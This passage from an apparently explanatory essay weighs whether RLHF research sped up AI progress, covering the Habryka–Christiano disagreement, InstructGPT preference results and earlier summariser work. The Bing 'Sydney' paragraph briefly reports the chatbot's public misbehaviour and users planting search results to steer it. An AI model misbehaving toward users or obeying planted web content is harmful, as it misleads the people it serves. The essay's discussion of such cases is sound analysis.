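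Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the size of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka was counting AI spending very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion amounted to 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he would probably agree on this definition. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano's estimate of a few days was for his own work, so it doesn't contradict his estimate for ChatGPT. They mainly disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to RLHF.

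Christiano took a related criticism more seriously. He thought the main argument that people like him had done harm was that researchers motivated by safety had helped train large language models at all, whether or not they used RLHF.

### Evidence that could settle it

The documents from 2020 support Habryka's view that the commercial value was foreseeable. By the middle of that year, people at OpenAI had suggested human feedback as a way to overcome the limits of prediction, and the company was advertising it to customers. But the documents don't suggest that anyone expected 100 million users within about two months. They also don't include the idea of a conversational product that anyone could use, to which Christiano gave much of the credit.

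An experiment could test whether imitation works nearly as well by starting with one language model and spending equal budgets on comparisons and on well-written conversations. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the equivalent test for summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives evidence on a cheaper alternative, prompting. People preferred the largest tuned model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt also contained a few examples. Prompting closed part of the gap, which supports Christiano's point about cruder techniques. An average of this kind wouldn't measure how a chatbot behaves when people try to make it say something embarrassing, which was Habryka's concern.

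In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly in public that Habryka called it economically unviable and took it as an example of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that it lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess. The chatbot could also search the web, and users had tried to plant search results that would steer it. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself much more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF.

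It is harder to establish whether others would have done the work anyway. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a group led by Florian Böhm was independently training a summariser in 2019, using RL on a reward learned from human evaluations. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained to score well on ROUGE. So others were pursuing the idea, but Böhm's group had ratings for only about 2,500 summaries, and Habryka's argument was about who would build the method on a commercial scale. Internal plans from other large laboratories before November 2022 would be better evidence. Later adoption, such as DeepSeek training R1 partly on a learned preference reward in 2025, can't settle the question because every developer had seen ChatGPT succeed by then.
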